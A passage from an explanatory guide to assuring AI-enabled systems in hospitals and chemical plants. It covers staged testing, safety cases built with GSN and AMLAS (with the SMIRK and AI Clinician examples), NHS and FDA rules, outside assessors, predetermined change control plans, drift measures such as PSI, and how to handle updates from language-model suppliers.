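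*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link between missing clinical studies and recalls. It followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers recalled 43. They recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one, and these raw figures resemble those of the earlier study. But devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Using a model that accounted for this and other differences, the researchers estimated that a typical device had a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with widely overlapping margins of error.

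When a device has no study behind it, hospitals know less about it and have more reason to run their own silent trial. They shouldn't treat the missing study as proof that the device is unsafe.

### The sequence in a plant

For operational technology, CISA recommends starting on equipment built for testing and moving to production only after enough testing elsewhere. Early tests can be crude, because quick repetition matters more than realism at that point. For the control-room panel in the chemical plant, the full sequence could look like this:

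1. Engineers replay historical data in the order the plant recorded them and check which faults the panel would have named, and when. They can't learn what would have happened if someone had followed its advice, because the records reflect what the operators actually did.
2. They connect the panel to a simulator, where they can follow the advice and observe the consequences. Later tests use hardware in the loop, meaning that real controllers and operator screens run against a simulated reactor. This can reveal delays and incompatible equipment, but not a fault that the simulator leaves out.
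3. The panel receives live data and records its advice without showing it. Engineers compare the advice with confirmed faults and with the operators' own decisions.
4. Operators see the advice, but the panel has no connection through which it could change a setting. Engineers measure how often operators accept it, and whether they notice when it is wrong.
5. At site acceptance, the plant checks the installed system against the agreed specification. Staff might disconnect a sensor, interrupt the network or switch the panel off to confirm that the screen shows the failure and the plant keeps running.

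Some of the checks in step 5 must happen before the panel receives live data, because a badly connected panel could slow the control network. CISA also advises plant owners to ask what the supplier has already tested and whether those results depend on a particular operating system or communication protocol.

A month without warnings in step 3 is less reassuring than it seems. A panel that checks the reactor every hour makes 720 checks in 30 days. If none produces a false warning, the plant can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.4% per check, or 36 false warnings a year. Consecutive checks are correlated, so the real uncertainty is greater. If no fault occurs during the month, the test also doesn't show whether the panel can detect one.

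None of these steps measures whether the plant is safer or more productive with the panel. The pilot at the Port Arthur refinery took place in a working plant, but it covered five forecast events and had no comparison group, which is too little to tell whether the panel helped. A company with several similar units could run a better test by switching the panel on and off in alternate weeks, in random order. Accidents would be too rare to compare, so engineers would have to measure something more frequent, such as alarms per shift or minutes outside the normal temperature range. Operators may carry what they learn from the panel into the weeks without it, which would make its effect look smaller. Keeping the panel on in some units and off in others for the whole test would reduce that problem if different crews ran them, but would require more units.

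## Safety cases: the written argument that a system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Suppose that in a hospital's silent trial, a sepsis alert flagged 82% of the septic patients whom staff had recognised late. Whether the alert is safe enough to switch on also depends on what happens to the other 18%, whether nurses will act on the alerts, and whether next year's patients resemble those in the trial. The safety case sets out this reasoning.

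Safety cases are much older than medical AI. Britain began to require them from offshore operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Under the EU's Seveso III Directive, chemical sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances must produce a similar document called a safety report. If such a site installs an advice panel in its control room, the safety report is a natural place to argue that the panel is safe.

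### Claims, context and evidence

Many engineers draw safety cases in goal structuring notation (GSN), a type of diagram with a different shape for each kind of part in the argument.

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the author divides a claim into smaller ones |
| Context | Rounded box | The setting and definitions that apply to a claim |
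| Assumption | Oval marked A | Something the author takes to be true |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a choice |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence |

A small diamond below a goal means that its author hasn't yet supported it. In words, part of an argument for the sepsis alert might run as follows, with invented figures:

1. Top goal: the alert is acceptably safe for adults on this hospital's general wards.
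2. Context: the model is version 3.2 with a threshold of 0.60, and nurses record vital signs at least every four hours.
3. Strategy: argue separately about each hazard, such as missed sepsis, unnecessary antibiotics and a broken data connection.
4. Goal for missed sepsis: at most 10 in every 100 septic patients receive treatment late.
5. Assumption: staff go on checking patients as carefully as before.
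6. Two supporting goals: the model flags in time at least 75% of the septic patients whom staff would otherwise recognise late, and nurses act on at least 90% of those alerts.
7. Solution for the first supporting goal: in the silent trial, the model flagged 164 of 200 such patients, or 82% (95% confidence interval 76% to 87%).

The argument is incomplete because a silent trial can't test the goal about nurses' responses. That goal needs a diamond until a pilot provides evidence. The context also limits the claim, so the hospital would need a new argument to use the alert in intensive care, even with the same model.

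### Hazard analysis as the source of requirements

The 75% in this example comes from a hazard analysis. Analysts list the ways patients could be harmed, work out how the model could contribute, and set requirements that keep the risk acceptable. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method, developed at the University of York, that starts with this analysis.

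Suppose 100 patients a year develop sepsis on the wards. Without the alert, staff recognise 70 of them in time and 30 late. To reduce the late cases to 10, the alert has to lead to timely treatment for 20 of those 30. If nurses act on 90% of the alerts, the share the model must flag is:

20 / (30 × 0.9) = 74%

The hospital rounds this up to 75%. The requirement covers only patients whom staff would otherwise recognise late, so the overall sensitivity a supplier reports is poor evidence that a model meets it. A model could flag 82 of the 100 septic patients by catching 68 of the 70 whom staff would recognise in time anyway and only 14 of the other 30. About 17 patients would still receive treatment late.

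Hawkins and colleagues also want analysts to consider what people contribute to safety, including the effects of automation bias. If staff came to rely on the alert and recognised only 65 patients in time by themselves, the alert would have to help 25 of the remaining 35, and the required share would rise to 79%.

Some errors are more dangerous than others. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car misreading a 40 mph sign, where reading 70 is more dangerous than reading 30. In a control room, a panel may do little harm if it reports a nitrogen supply failure when the pressure controller has actually failed, because using the backup supply is tolerable either way. But if the nitrogen supply has failed and the panel reports a controller failure, the operator may try to adjust a nitrogen flow that no longer exists. The plant should set a separate, stricter limit for this second error.

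### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) has six stages, each of which produces part of the safety argument.

| Stage | What goes in | What the team produces | What the team must argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its setting and the model's role | Safety requirements for the machine-learning component | The component meets them in that setting |
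| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of checking them | They preserve the original intent, and the model meets them |
| 3. Data | The measurable requirements | Data requirements with reasons; three datasets; a log of how the team made them; results of checking them | The data are good enough to build and test the model |
| 4. Learning | The measurable requirements; development and internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results | The model passes the internal test, and the team made it in a suitable way |
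| 5. Verification | The model; the measurable requirements; verification data | Verification results and a log | The model meets each requirement in an independent check |
| 6. Deployment | The model; the system's safety requirements and descriptions; realistic scenarios | Integration test results; a log of erroneous behaviour | The component meets its safety requirements inside the whole system, and will continue to |

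In stage 1, other safeguards can reduce what the model has to achieve. A panel needs less evidence if the plant has an independent shutdown system. The team may assume at this stage that the requirements it received are correct, but the safety case for the whole plant or ward has to justify that assumption.

In Stage 2, the team turns a general need, such as recognising sepsis sooner, into numerical requirements. These must cover robustness as well as performance, for example that the alert still works when a laboratory result is missing. Experts can review the requirements, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them and see whether it is safe.

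In stage 3, the team checks whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is difficult because conditions can combine in so many ways. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system for recognising 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The team can't expect to have examples of every combination, but it should find the gaps and explain why they are acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues also cite a model for predicting kidney failure that doctors would use for both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from men.

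Stages 4 and 5 both involve testing. In stage 4, developers can use the internal test data repeatedly to choose between models. Stage 5 uses verification data that the developers never see, which other people collect with the aim of making the model fail.

In stage 6, the team predicts which errors will occur in use and designs the system to tolerate them. It also monitors the assumptions behind the argument. For the control-room panel, one such assumption is that the plant still uses the same catalyst.

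The team may need to return to earlier stages, since a failed verification may reveal a gap in the data or an unrealistic requirement. AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, and mainly models that developers train on labelled examples before use. Its argument patterns also leave some claims for others to support, including the claim that the system behaves safely in operation.

### SMIRK: an open safety case for car braking

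The fullest open example of the method is for an automatic braking system rather than one that advises people. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the software, data and safety argument for SMIRK, which brakes when a car is about to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with no more than one pedestrian. Even for this narrow use, the safety case has 34 components, including datasets, logs, test results and arguments.

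The hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the driver can't prevent. The team therefore set limits on both errors and added a "safety cage", which includes a second model that rejects images unlike those in the training data. The independent verification produced these results:

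| Error | Limit | Without the second model | With the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

SMIRK failed one of the two requirements without the second model. Adding that model let SMIRK meet both, but it then missed pedestrians in almost 18 times as many images. A safety case that reported only the drop in false detections would have hidden the increase in missed pedestrians.

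The published figures also point to a problem that the average does not show. The second model added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them involved the only adult man in the verification data, a construction worker. Each type of pedestrian appeared in about the same number of images, so SMIRK must have missed him in roughly 8% of the images within 50 m, which is above the limit. It also had to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found a miss rate of 0.81%.

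SMIRK can still brake for a pedestrian it misses in some images. In the main simulated driving tests, it braked in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK didn't brake in any of the 13 scenarios with objects such as cones and cubes. These are good results for a simulation with eight human figures, but Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

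### Applying the method to sepsis treatment

Researchers from Imperial College London and York applied the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses for patients with sepsis in intensive care. It covers intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazardous decisions:

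- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure;
- giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient with high blood pressure;
- giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid;
- giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient with normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid.

The AI Clinician was trained by reinforcement learning on past patient records, with a reward when a patient survived and a penalty when one died. The researchers added a penalty for each hazardous decision in the records and retrained the system. They then compared its recommendations with clinicians' decisions at 984,269 points in past patients' treatment.

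| Source of the decision | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

Retraining helped, but the AI Clinician still recommended a hazardous decision almost 19,000 times, because a penalty discourages such decisions without ruling them out. To meet a safety requirement that it never recommend one, the hospital would need a separate rule to block them.

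Like a hard dose limit, such a rule could interfere with unusual but correct treatment, since doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after some kinds of brain haemorrhage. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, acknowledges that there is no agreed correct treatment for sepsis that could be used to define an unsafe recommendation. An independent panel of intensive-care specialists validated the study's scenarios. A safety case for the AI Clinician should likewise record who chose the four hazards and why, so that other doctors can dispute the choice.

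The comparison with clinicians is also weak. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the records probably included some dying patients whom doctors had chosen not to treat for low blood pressure, which would make the clinicians look less safe. They didn't measure whether the AI's recommendations would have improved patients' health, and the project didn't cover data management or testing on wards. They call their approach "necessary but not sufficient", which is fair, since it supplies only part of a safety case.

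### Clinical safety cases in the English NHS

In England, two NHS standards already call for safety cases for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a manufacturer shows that it meets DCB0129 by producing a clinical risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. It must also appoint a clinical safety officer, currently a registered health or care professional, who reviews the risks and signs off the product.

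Under DCB0160, the hospital must assess the risks of using the product locally and write its own safety case, not simply copy the manufacturer's. If the manufacturer assumes that nurses record vital signs every four hours, the hospital has to find out whether they do so at night. If they don't, it must change the practice or show that the alert is safe with less frequent readings.

NHS England's guidance for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, describes DCB0129 as legally required. But NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies for now need only "have regard to" the standards, so they can depart from them for a good reason. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 make it possible to impose a duty to comply and to extend it to IT suppliers. NHS England expects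 future versions of the standards to use these powers.

The current versions date from 2018. A review began in December 2024, partly because of the risks of AI, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). In 11 focus groups held in 2025, participants wanted to keep the standards mandatory but said that they didn't cover AI adequately and that the means of ensuring compliance were insufficient. In a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, NHS England asked whether lower-risk products should face fewer requirements, whether the safety documents need revising, and whether its guidance should extend to AI. It plans to publish a response before revising the standards. In the meantime, a manufacturer could use AMLAS to produce evidence about its model and include it in the clinical safety case report.

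### Objections and replies

A safety case can give people false confidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They missed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft and left many others unresolved. An independent adviser had endorsed the work without checking it properly.

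Nancy Leveson, who had earlier studied the Therac-25 accidents, argued in 2011 that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She wanted engineers to look for ways it could be unsafe, and noted that there was little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Supporters reply that a good safety case starts with hazards and makes the reasoning easier to challenge. Both views can be right, because the result depends on who challenges the reasoning and what happens when they find a flaw.

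One remedy is to record counter-arguments, often called defeaters, in the safety case itself. The GSN standard has included a way to draw them since 2021. For the sepsis alert, the list might begin like this:

| Counter-argument | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The silent trial ran in summer, and winter infections may look different | Repeat the analysis on winter patients | Open |
| Nurses may take the absence of an alert as reassurance | Measure how many patients they recognise without an alert during the pilot | Open |
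| The model may flag patients only after a doctor has ordered antibiotics | Count only alerts that came before the order | Resolved; the 82% already excludes later alerts |

The authors may record only doubts that they can answer, so the hospital should ask people outside the project to add their own. It should also decide in advance which open items would delay the launch. SMIRK had some independent scrutiny, since one company built the model and another led the verification. Publication is useful too, because outsiders can work out the probable problem with the construction worker from the tables. But the Nimrod case shows that independence doesn't help if the reviewer fails to do the work.

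Another objection is that a safety case rarely states how confident anyone should be in its conclusion. Every step of an argument can look convincing while the whole is still doubtful. For example, if the top claim depends on ten independent supporting claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. If they are not independent, it could be as low as 50%.

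Researchers have proposed ways to calculate an overall figure, but in 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA found that such methods could give implausible results. The inputs are also often guesses, because nobody can measure the probability that a hazard analysis is complete. It is more useful to give numbers where tests provide them, identify the weakest claim, and say what result would lead the hospital to withdraw the alert.

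Safety cases can also become so long that nobody reads them. Haddon-Cave recommended making them succinct and easy to understand. A hospital could give the person who approves the alert a few pages with the main argument, the assumptions and every unresolved counter-argument, and keep the 34 or so supporting items for specialists. The clinical safety officer would have to update those pages whenever an assumption failed.

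### Arguing for contestability and auditability

Engineers can use the same structure to argue for properties other than safety, in what they call an assurance case. Hawkins and colleagues include a property such as interpretability among the model's safety requirements only if it is clearly linked to safety. By that test, a hospital could include the nurse's ability to reject a false alert, but perhaps not a patient's right to an explanation after an error that did no harm. Contestability and auditability therefore need their own top-level claims.

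Auditability is well suited to a safety case. The hospital might claim that an independent person can reconstruct any alert from the past eight years. To test this, it could choose 59 alerts at random and ask an outsider to reconstruct each one from the records. If all 59 attempts succeeded, the hospital could be 95% confident that more than 95% of alerts could be reconstructed. The logs that AMLAS requires would help show how the team built and tested the model, but the hospital would need other records to show what a particular nurse saw.

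Contestability is harder to demonstrate. A hospital might claim that anyone who challenges the alert gets a decision within 30 days from someone with the power to change it. The hospital can measure the delay and check the reviewer's authority, but a low number of complaints doesn't show that people are satisfied, since patients may not know the alert exists. The share of challenges that succeed doesn't show whether the reviewer is fair either, because some challenges are wrong.

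The hospital could test the process by submitting challenges whose answers it already knows. Some would describe real faults, such as a threshold that causes false alerts after surgery, and others would be mistaken. If the reviewer upheld the real faults and rejected the mistaken challenges, that would be good evidence for the claim. Disputes about values, such as how many unnecessary courses of antibiotics are acceptable to prevent one late diagnosis, have no known answer. For those, the hospital can show only who took part in the decision, what reasons they gave and how someone can reopen it.

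## Outside assessment and control of later changes

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go ahead, so someone outside the project should check their evidence. Even a thorough check applies only to the system as it was at the time. A new model version, blood analyser or catalyst can make the result out of date.

### Who checks the evidence

| Assessor | What it examines | Who selects it |
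|---|---|---|
| FDA | The developer's documents and test results for a medical device | The law |
| EU notified body | The provider's quality system and technical documentation | The provider, which also pays |
| Medicines inspectors | A factory's records, equipment and staff | A public authority |
| Industrial certifier, such as DNV | Whatever the contract covers | The supplier or plant owner, which also pays |
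| Hospital accreditor | The hospital's policies for choosing and monitoring AI | The hospital, which also pays |

FDA's scrutiny depends on the device's risk and novelty. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* notes that many devices in the lowest risk class, and some in the middle one, need no review before sale. Most others take the 510(k) route. New kinds of device can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest need full premarket approval. On all three routes, FDA relies mainly on test results that the developer submits.

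A notified body may examine the full documentation for only a sample of a company's medium-risk devices. Annex VII of the AI Act is stricter in one respect, because an assessor that isn't satisfied with the provider's tests must run its own.

Medicines inspectors visit the factory that uses a model, but usually not the company that built it. In the draft Annex 22, PIC/S therefore expects the manufacturer to hold and review the documentation even if a supplier did all the training and testing. According to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), a drug manufacturer told US inspectors that it had used AI to write specifications, procedures and production records. In its warning letter of April 2026, FDA called the failure to review those documents a violation. FDA also required an authorised person in the quality unit to clear any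 AI output or recommendation, but did not specify how thorough that review must be.

In 2023, DNV, a Norwegian certification company, published a recommended practice for assuring AI-enabled systems. A chemical company could hire DNV to examine its control-room panel, but usually no law requires this, and the contract might not cover how operators respond to wrong advice. In 2025, the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, issued voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance has seven elements, including monitoring, staff training and reporting of safety events.

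### How good and how independent the checks are

There is little direct evidence on how often these assessors catch faults in AI. Studies of similar checks give reasons for caution, especially when the assessed company pays the assessor.

In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For one group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. Software assessment in Europe may be less corrupt than the usual audits in Gujarat were, but a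 notified body also depends on fees from the companies it certifies.

Accreditation may not improve results either. In 2018, Miranda Lam and colleagues compared US hospitals accredited by private organisations with hospitals that only state inspectors had reviewed. The 30-day death rate was 10.2% at the accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The study wasn't randomised and predates accreditation for AI, but it is a reason not to treat a certificate as evidence of better care.

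Outsiders also have little material for checking the assessors' work. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the public summaries of 168 devices from 2024. Only 26 summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the data. The FDA may have seen more than the summaries contain, but a hospital can't tell from them whether anyone tested a device on patients like its own.

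Assessors need technical knowledge as well as independence. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, a position paper from the international trade association for drug companies, warns that inspectors short of time may misunderstand AI, and recommends training them with the help of industry experts. Inspectors need this training, but companies that supply most of it will also influence what inspectors regard as good enough.

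### Certifying a product or a management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for an organisation's AI management system, including policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and continual improvement. An auditor who certifies a company against it examines how the company manages AI but doesn't establish that any particular product works. A company that followed its procedures could hold the certificate and still sell a sepsis alert that misses two in three cases. The certificate may also cover only some departments, so a buyer should check its scope.

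A company can have a certified quality system and still sell a substandard product. A German notified body certified the quality system of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse for years, while the company filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the auditors. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

Assessing a product gives better evidence of its error rate than assessing the company does, but weaker evidence of how the company will act in future. The hospital has to find out for itself whether the alert works on a particular ward, whether nurses will catch its mistakes, and whether patients will do better, because neither kind of assessment establishes any of this.

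### Why approval covers one version in one setting

FDA clearance lets a developer sell an alert to any hospital that uses it as the label describes. But the evidence comes from a particular version tested on particular patients. A different hospital or even a different file format can change the results, as the tests of Epic's model and the kidney model showed. A model that keeps learning can also gradually become a different product from the one FDA reviewed.

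A developer must generally apply to FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If every retraining required a new application, developers might leave known faults in place to avoid the delay. Congress therefore allowed FDA to approve some changes in advance.

### The predetermined change control plan

A predetermined change control plan describes future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test them. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), divides a plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment, as did the 2024 version it replaced.

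Suppose a hospital laboratory replaces the analyser that measures lactate. The new one usually gives lower readings than the old one, so a sepsis alert will underestimate some patients' risk. If every reading were 20% lower, software could divide it by 0.8 and the model could stay as it was. But suppose the difference varies between patients in a way that no simple formula corrects, and the supplier has to retrain the model. Its plan, with invented details, might contain these entries:

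| Part of the plan | Entry for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model on results from a new lactate analyser, for the same patients and purpose. Install it by hand, only at hospitals with that analyser |
| Protocol: data management | The laboratory runs both analysers on the same samples for several months. No patient appears in both training and test data |
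| Protocol: retraining | Begins when a laboratory announces a new analyser. The model's parameters may change, but not its structure |
| Protocol: performance evaluation | Sensitivity is above 75% with 95% confidence. No major patient group does more than 5 percentage points worse than before. False alerts don't increase |
| Protocol: update procedures | Tell staff what changed, revise the instructions, monitor the new version and keep the old one available |
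| Impact assessment | Benefit: sepsis recognised despite lower readings. Risk: worse results at hospitals with the old analyser. Control: separate versions |

In its 2024 text, FDA asks for an impact assessment that compares each modified version with the unmodified device, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and explains how the tests control those risks. The assessment should also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect, since two changes can each pass a test and still cause problems together.

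The supplier retrains version 3.2 to produce version 3.3 and tests both on 400 septic patients whose blood the laboratory measured on both analysers.

| Sensitivity | Old analyser | New analyser |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3.2 | 80% | 71% |
| Version 3.3 | 74% | 81% |

Beating version 3.2 on the new readings would be too easy a test, because those readings lowered its performance. The fair comparison is with the 80% it achieved on the old readings. The FDA wants manufacturers to compare a modified device with both the original version and the latest one, which prevents small losses from accumulating. If each update could have a sensitivity 2 points below that of the previous version, five updates could lower sensitivity by 10 points without any of them failing.

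*Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), by Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at FDA, proposes three measurements for separating changes in a model from changes in its data. In this example, learning is the 10 points that retraining gains on the new readings. Potential, the effect of the data alone, is the 9 points that version 3.2 lost when the analyser changed. Retention is how well the model still does on earlier data. Version 3.3 is 6 points worse than version 3.2 on the old readings, so a second hospital that still has the old analyser should keep version 3.2. The change of analyser was rapid, and in the paper's simulations, rapid changes in the patient population forced a trade-off between learning and retention, while gradual ones allowed both to remain stable.

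Version 3.3 fails the criterion for patient groups, although it appears to pass on overall sensitivity, which has a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 85%. Among the 60 septic patients who had recently had surgery, it catches 42, compared with 47 for version 3.2 on the old readings, a fall of 8 percentage points. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the supplier can't argue that after seeing the result. Under the protocol FDA recommends, the supplier must record the failure and not release the update. It may repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, for example that someone loaded the surgical results in the wrong units.

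Because the update failed, the hospital still has version 3.2, which now catches 71% of cases. To avoid this, the laboratory could keep the old analyser for ward samples until the supplier has a version that passes. Otherwise the hospital has to decide whether the alert is still worth using at that detection rate.

### What a plan allows and who checks the result

A plan can cover retraining on new data, new makes of equipment that supply the same kind of input, and limited new inputs such as age. It can also cover automatic updates, for which FDA suggests setting clear limits. All changes must stay within the device's intended use. If the supplier wanted to use the ward alert on children, it would almost certainly need a new application. If a company departs from its plan, the device would generally become illegal to sell.

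*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports a real update under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original on data from patients who hadn't contributed to retraining. Its performance in subgroups could not fall below the previous version's by more than an agreed margin.

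Few manufacturers use these plans so far. Only 28 of the 168 devices in the 2024 survey had one.

The main weakness is that the FDA reviews the method in advance but doesn't normally review the result before an update reaches patients. The manufacturer runs the test and decides whether the update passed. Fixed criteria and protected test data make it harder for the manufacturer to judge its own update too favorably, and they are better than no outside control. But a hospital should still ask for the test results of every update, and if the change affects an important input, it should run the new version for a few weeks without using its output in care.

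European law has a similar but less detailed provision. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider defined the change in advance during the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be, and that the concept has no direct equivalent in EU device law, where notified bodies oversee changes. A supplier could therefore need to assess the same retraining under two different sets of rules.

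### Annex 22 and changes around the model

The FDA's plan concerns changes a manufacturer makes to its product. Clauses 10.1 to 10.4 of the draft Annex 22 apply to the medicine factory that uses a model, so they also cover changes in the model's surroundings.

| Clause | What the factory should do | Example from tablet inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1 Change control | Document and evaluate any change to the model, system or process, including the objects it examines, and justify any decision not to retest | A new supplier's coating is slightly creamier |
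| 10.2 Configuration control | Detect unauthorised changes to the tested model | Someone replaces the model file without approval |
| 10.3 Performance monitoring | Regularly check the measures that define acceptable performance | A dimming lamp makes the model miss cracks |
| 10.4 Input monitoring | Regularly check that inputs still fall within the intended use, and define measures of drift | Images gradually become darker |

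The clauses cover different failures. Software can compare the model file's hash with an approved value every morning, but a fading lamp won't change the hash. Performance monitoring would reveal the missed cracks only if inspectors re-examined some of the tablets the model accepted. Change control depends on the purchasing department telling the model's owner about the new coating.

The draft Annex 22 is stricter than FDA about learning during use, which PIC/S rules out for critical applications. Models can still be retrained between approved versions, subject to evaluation. IFPMA suggests that companies could eventually use post-approval change plans with fixed performance criteria for models that update themselves, which would bring medicines manufacturing closer to FDA's approach to devices. The draft is also stricter about ordinary changes. Under clause 10.1, a factory would have to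 evaluate a new analyser before relying on it. Hospitals would do well to adopt the same rule, because the supplier of a sepsis tool may never hear about a new analyser.

### Detecting drift

*From Bench to Bedside*, an article on governing health care AI, notes that FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses monitoring plans for detecting data drift after sale. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current distribution of an input with an earlier one:

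PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of earlier results in band i, and aᵢ is the share of current results in that band. The index is zero if nothing has changed. Banks developed a rule of thumb in which values below 0.1 mean little change and values above 0.25 a large one. For the new lactate analyser, the calculation might look like this:

| Lactate (mmol/L) | Before | After | Contribution to PSI |
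|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 60% | 70% | 0.015 |
| 2 to 4 | 30% | 24% | 0.013 |
| Above 4 | 10% | 6% | 0.020 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.05 |

Under the usual rule, this change counts as unimportant, even though the alert's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 71%. The index gives no extra weight to the few high readings that the alert depends on. A hospital should therefore set its threshold for the index by simulating changes that would worsen the model's performance, rather than copying a threshold from banking.

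PSI can also miss changes in how inputs relate to each other, because it is calculated for one input at a time. For example, two reactor thermometers could start to disagree while each stays within its usual range. PSI also doesn't measure changes in how an input relates to the outcome. If surgeons adopt one drug that raises heart rate in healthy patients and another that lowers it, the overall distribution of heart rates might barely move while the link between heart rate and sepsis weakens. Small samples can cause false alarms. With ten bands and only 100 new patients, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09.

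Measuring the alert's errors directly avoids some of these problems but takes longer. A ward group with 100 septic patients a year sees about 25 in a quarter. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 71%, the alert would catch about 18 of them instead of 20, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The fastest protection when the laboratory changes analysers is a rule that it must warn the alert's owner beforehand.

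### When a language-model supplier changes the model

A hospital that rents a language model over the internet may have no say in when it changes. The supplier may retire a version and give customers only a few months to move to another. The replacement may be better on average but worse at the hospital's task.

*ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for governing clinical AI, recommends change logs, a way to restore the previous version, regression tests and a silent run before an update gains more autonomy. A regression test repeats stored cases to find what has become worse. Suppose a hospital runs 500 cases through both versions. The old version gives wrong advice in 40, and the new one corrects 20 of those but makes 12 new mistakes. The error rate falls from 8% to 6.4%, but clinicians should still read the 12 new mistakes, because they may include a dangerous dose in a type of case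 where staff have learned to trust the system. The hospital should run each case several times, as with any test of a language model.

A hospital cannot return to the old version once the supplier has retired it. The contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice of updates and to keep the old version available for longer than testing takes. If testing takes four months and the notice period is three, the hospital must be ready to work without the assistant. The hospital could keep a version indefinitely by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would then have to maintain the system and fix security problems itself.

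These updates are hard to fit into FDA's change plans. FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can test, and adopting whatever model the supplier offers next is not a specific modification. A device maker could instead commit to a fixed test for any replacement, but it would have to persuade FDA that the test covers errors a new model might introduce.

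Some developers also use a second language model as a judge to choose between versions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. In its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, FDA suggests testing modified devices again on benchmarks and asks how to evaluate a supervising machine, but does not say what evidence is needed for a change chosen by a judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such change. The proposal is untested, but it addresses a real risk. Judges from different model families can share the same errors, so a developer could select an update because the judge makes the same mistake as the updated model.

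### Thresholds, owners and withdrawal rules

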